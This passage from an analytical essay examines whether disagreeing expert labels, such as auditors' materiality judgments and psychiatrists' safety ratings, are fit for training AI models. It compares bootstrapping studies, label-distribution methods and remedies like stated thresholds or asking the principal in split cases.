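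The law defines materiality by what would matter to a reasonable investor, so an auditor's label is only indirect evidence of it. Polling investors would be more direct, but it would show what actual investors think, and courts may expect more of a reasonable investor.

Coyne recommends splitting a labelling task into parts and choosing the labellers for each part separately. Auditors could say whether an error hides a missed forecast or breaks the terms of a loan, which are mostly questions of fact. Investors could then say whether the error would affect their decisions.

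### Experiments with experts who disagree

Psychiatrists face a similar problem when they judge whether an AI model's answer is safe. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models had given to invented users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute session on using the scales, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the likelihood of harm.

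The psychiatrists agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit disorder, so the labels were less reliable where a mistake could do more harm. These figures can't be compared with the auditors' correlations from the 1980s, because the intraclass correlation also counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

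Differences in strictness had a large effect on scores for how well an answer set out the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A more lenient colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the strict psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. According to interviews, they disagreed because the strict psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

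Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is a matter of principle and that more raters would not resolve it. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is. This dispute also looks fairly easy to settle, because "remind the user that this is an AI" could be a written rule. But the developers would have to choose that rule, since averaging the ratings would never produce it. The SEC's staff made a similar choice in 2006 when they required both the rollover and iron curtain methods.

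Experts can agree closely when they share written criteria. For *AStockArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade shares, two of the researchers, both with academic backgrounds in finance, checked trades against reports and account records. They gave the same label 95.8% of the time before discussing their differences, with an average kappa of 0.81 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). The researchers then gave GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra a few worked examples with the agreed labels and the reasons for them. On the remaining trades, GPT-6 Pro matched the agreed labels 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 92% of the time.

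These results are encouraging for the factual parts of a materiality judgment, such as whether the records support a manager's explanation. They are weaker evidence for judgments about whether an investor would care. The two labellers also worked on the same project, so outsiders might have agreed with them less.

Labels from real audits often come from one person, which hides any disagreement. *MetaShare* (2026) used 4,896 labels that audit practitioners had assigned during their work, rating risks in clients' accounts as high, medium or none, and set aside 910 of them to test AI agents. *MetaShare* acknowledges that accuracy on this test means agreement with a single expert. If two practitioners typically agreed on 85% of the items, a model that scored 95% would probably have learned the habits of the person or firm that supplied the labels. About 72% of all the labels were "none", so a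 model that always answered "none" would probably score close to 72%.

Models may also fail to identify which cases divide experts. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested whether nine models could find places in French court decisions where the court relied on a law without explicitly citing it. Seven of the nine reported false citations significantly more often in cases where legal experts had disagreed. The models were no less confident about these cases, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy was about twice as large as in the other cases. Some of the false reports may have been defensible, since the official answer to a disputed case is open to doubt.

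### Models that outperform the judge they copy

A model of an inconsistent judge can be more accurate than the judge. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed this with the same kind of equation that researchers used for policy capturing. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used scores from a personality test to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared both the ratings and the equation's predictions with those diagnoses.

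| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Equation copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Equation copying that average | 0.33 |
| Best equation fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The equation was more accurate than the psychologist it was modelled on in 25 of the 29 comparisons. An equation always gives the same answer for the same scores, and Goldberg's figures imply that this consistency added about 0.07 to the typical correlation. The equation also lost about 0.05 because the psychologists had some skill at recognising patterns that a weighted sum of scores cannot represent. Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments had already removed most of the inconsistency, so an equation modelled on the average was no more accurate than the average itself.

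Equations that copy experts' judgments do only slightly better than the experts themselves. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found that equations beat the people they copied by an average of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, which could easily be due to chance. In the task closest to auditing, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 large companies would go bankrupt, and the equations beat them by 0.03.

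In a newer example, *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of people's chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The researchers turned down the randomness in its choices, so that it favoured the most probable move and avoided mistakes that only a few players made. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that this works if the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

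Auditors' mistakes may well be correlated, because clients put similar pressure on many of them. If 60% of auditors would waive a misstatement because the client objects, a model that always gives the most common answer will waive it every time. In that case, reducing the randomness in the model's answers makes them more consistent but also more biased toward the client.

Goldberg could show that the equations were better only because the patients had diagnoses, and Zhang and colleagues could make their comparison only because chess games have winners. Without the diagnoses, Goldberg would have known that the equations were consistent but not whether they were more accurate. Materiality judgments have no such outcome to check against. If developers score a model by its agreement with auditors, it loses a point each time it correctly disagrees with them. Goldberg also quotes a warning from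 Cronbach and Gleser that a model will copy any misconception its judges share.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers have several ways to deal with disagreement in labels, and each addresses a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Get labels from investors | The lean of auditors and managers | Fees for many participants |
| Have the principal state a threshold | Differences in strictness | Decisions in advance |
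| Predict the spread of opinion | False certainty | Several labels for every case |
| Require reasons | Hidden differences in standards | More expert time per label |
| Learn from outcomes | Any shared lean | Years of waiting and access to private files |
| Have the agent ask when opinion is split | Mistakes in close cases | The principal's attention |

Labels from investors fit the definition of materiality best. The CFA Institute has argued that any discussion of materiality must allow for differences between the people who prepare, audit and use accounts. But investors' labels are expensive. Christensen and colleagues paid $46 per response, and at that rate, asking ten investors about each of 1,000 cases would cost $460,000 if each response covered one case. Those investors' answers also moved towards whatever threshold they had just seen, so the labels a developer bought could easily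 contain a new bias.

Giving an agent a stated threshold takes much less work than training it on professional judgments. The principal could tell the agent to report every error above $200,000, and any smaller one that affects a bonus or a loan. This should work well for internal bookkeeping, where the principal is also the reader. It is less suitable for published accounts, because managers may prefer a high threshold and no list of exceptions covers every circumstance.

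A model could instead predict how opinion divides. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that developers should train models on the full distribution of labels. A model trained this way could report, for example, that about 60% of auditors would call an error material. Ten labels give a rough estimate, since the standard error of a 60% share is about 15 percentage points. The same share could also arise because every auditor is wavering, or because six always say yes and four always say no. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by repeating the case with the same people.

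Some of the most capable kinds of model may be worse at predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that training models to reason their way to answers a computer can check made them worse at this when people's answers varied widely. These models were better at predicting the majority's answer than at predicting how many people would disagree with it.

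Asking auditors for reasons can show whether they disagree about the facts, the threshold or the reader they have in mind, as the interviews did with the psychiatrists. But asking can backfire if auditors already favour an answer, as the study by Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher suggests. Having people rank the reasons also introduces bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that people comparing answers may prefer long ones, or fluent ones that are wrong.

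Developers might detect a bias that all professionals share by looking at outcomes, such as later restatements, lawsuits or unusual share price moves. For share prices, Brennan and Gray mention 1991 tables by Macey and co-authors that show how large a one-day move must be to stand out at different kinds of company. But restatements are rare. At the 3% rate in the American inspection files, 10,000 audits would provide only about 300 examples, and managers would have decided which errors to include. When an auditor makes a client correct an error before publication, nobody finds out whether investors would have minded it. A model trained on such data might mainly learn to predict which errors get caught.

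An agent could also ask the principal about cases that are likely to divide people. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 825 passages of speech that experts had already labelled. The models' majority answer was less accurate when they disagreed, so their disagreement helped to identify difficult cases. Using models from different companies was important because telling a model to imitate different experts produced little variation.

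Agreement between models is a weaker signal. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models made such similar errors that they were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. An agent that asks its principal only when models disagree would therefore miss some of its worst mistakes, though asking too often would overwhelm the principal with trivial questions.

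### Unfit, or usable with a record of their source

Jafari and colleagues' results support the view that labels like these are unfit for training, at least in the usual averaged form. An average of conflicting standards may match no one's actual standard, and adding more labels makes it look more precise. The case is even stronger for materiality, because there is no answer key that would reveal a bias the auditors share. A firm that trained a model on its own auditors' decisions could easily mistake consistency for accuracy.

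The opposing view is that labels are usable if developers keep the disagreement and record where each label came from. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should preserve variation in human labels when they train language models. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend methods that learn from experts' disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

A useful record of a materiality judgment would include the person's profession and firm, the reader they had in mind, the facts they saw and whether a client was pressing for an answer. These details are easy to record at the time but would be very hard to reconstruct later. Developers could then train one model on auditors and another on analysts, and show the principal both answers about the $900,000 item. They could also leave out labels from auditors who were under pressure, or test whether those labels differed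 from the rest.

Recorded judgments cannot reveal a bias that every group of professionals shares. For example, auditors, analysts and managers may all have learned the same 5% rule of thumb. The judgments are still good enough to train a model that predicts what a particular group would decide, which could help a firm find inconsistent decisions in its own files. Training a model to predict what would matter to investors also requires evidence from investors. Developers who lack that evidence should describe the model's answers as professional custom.
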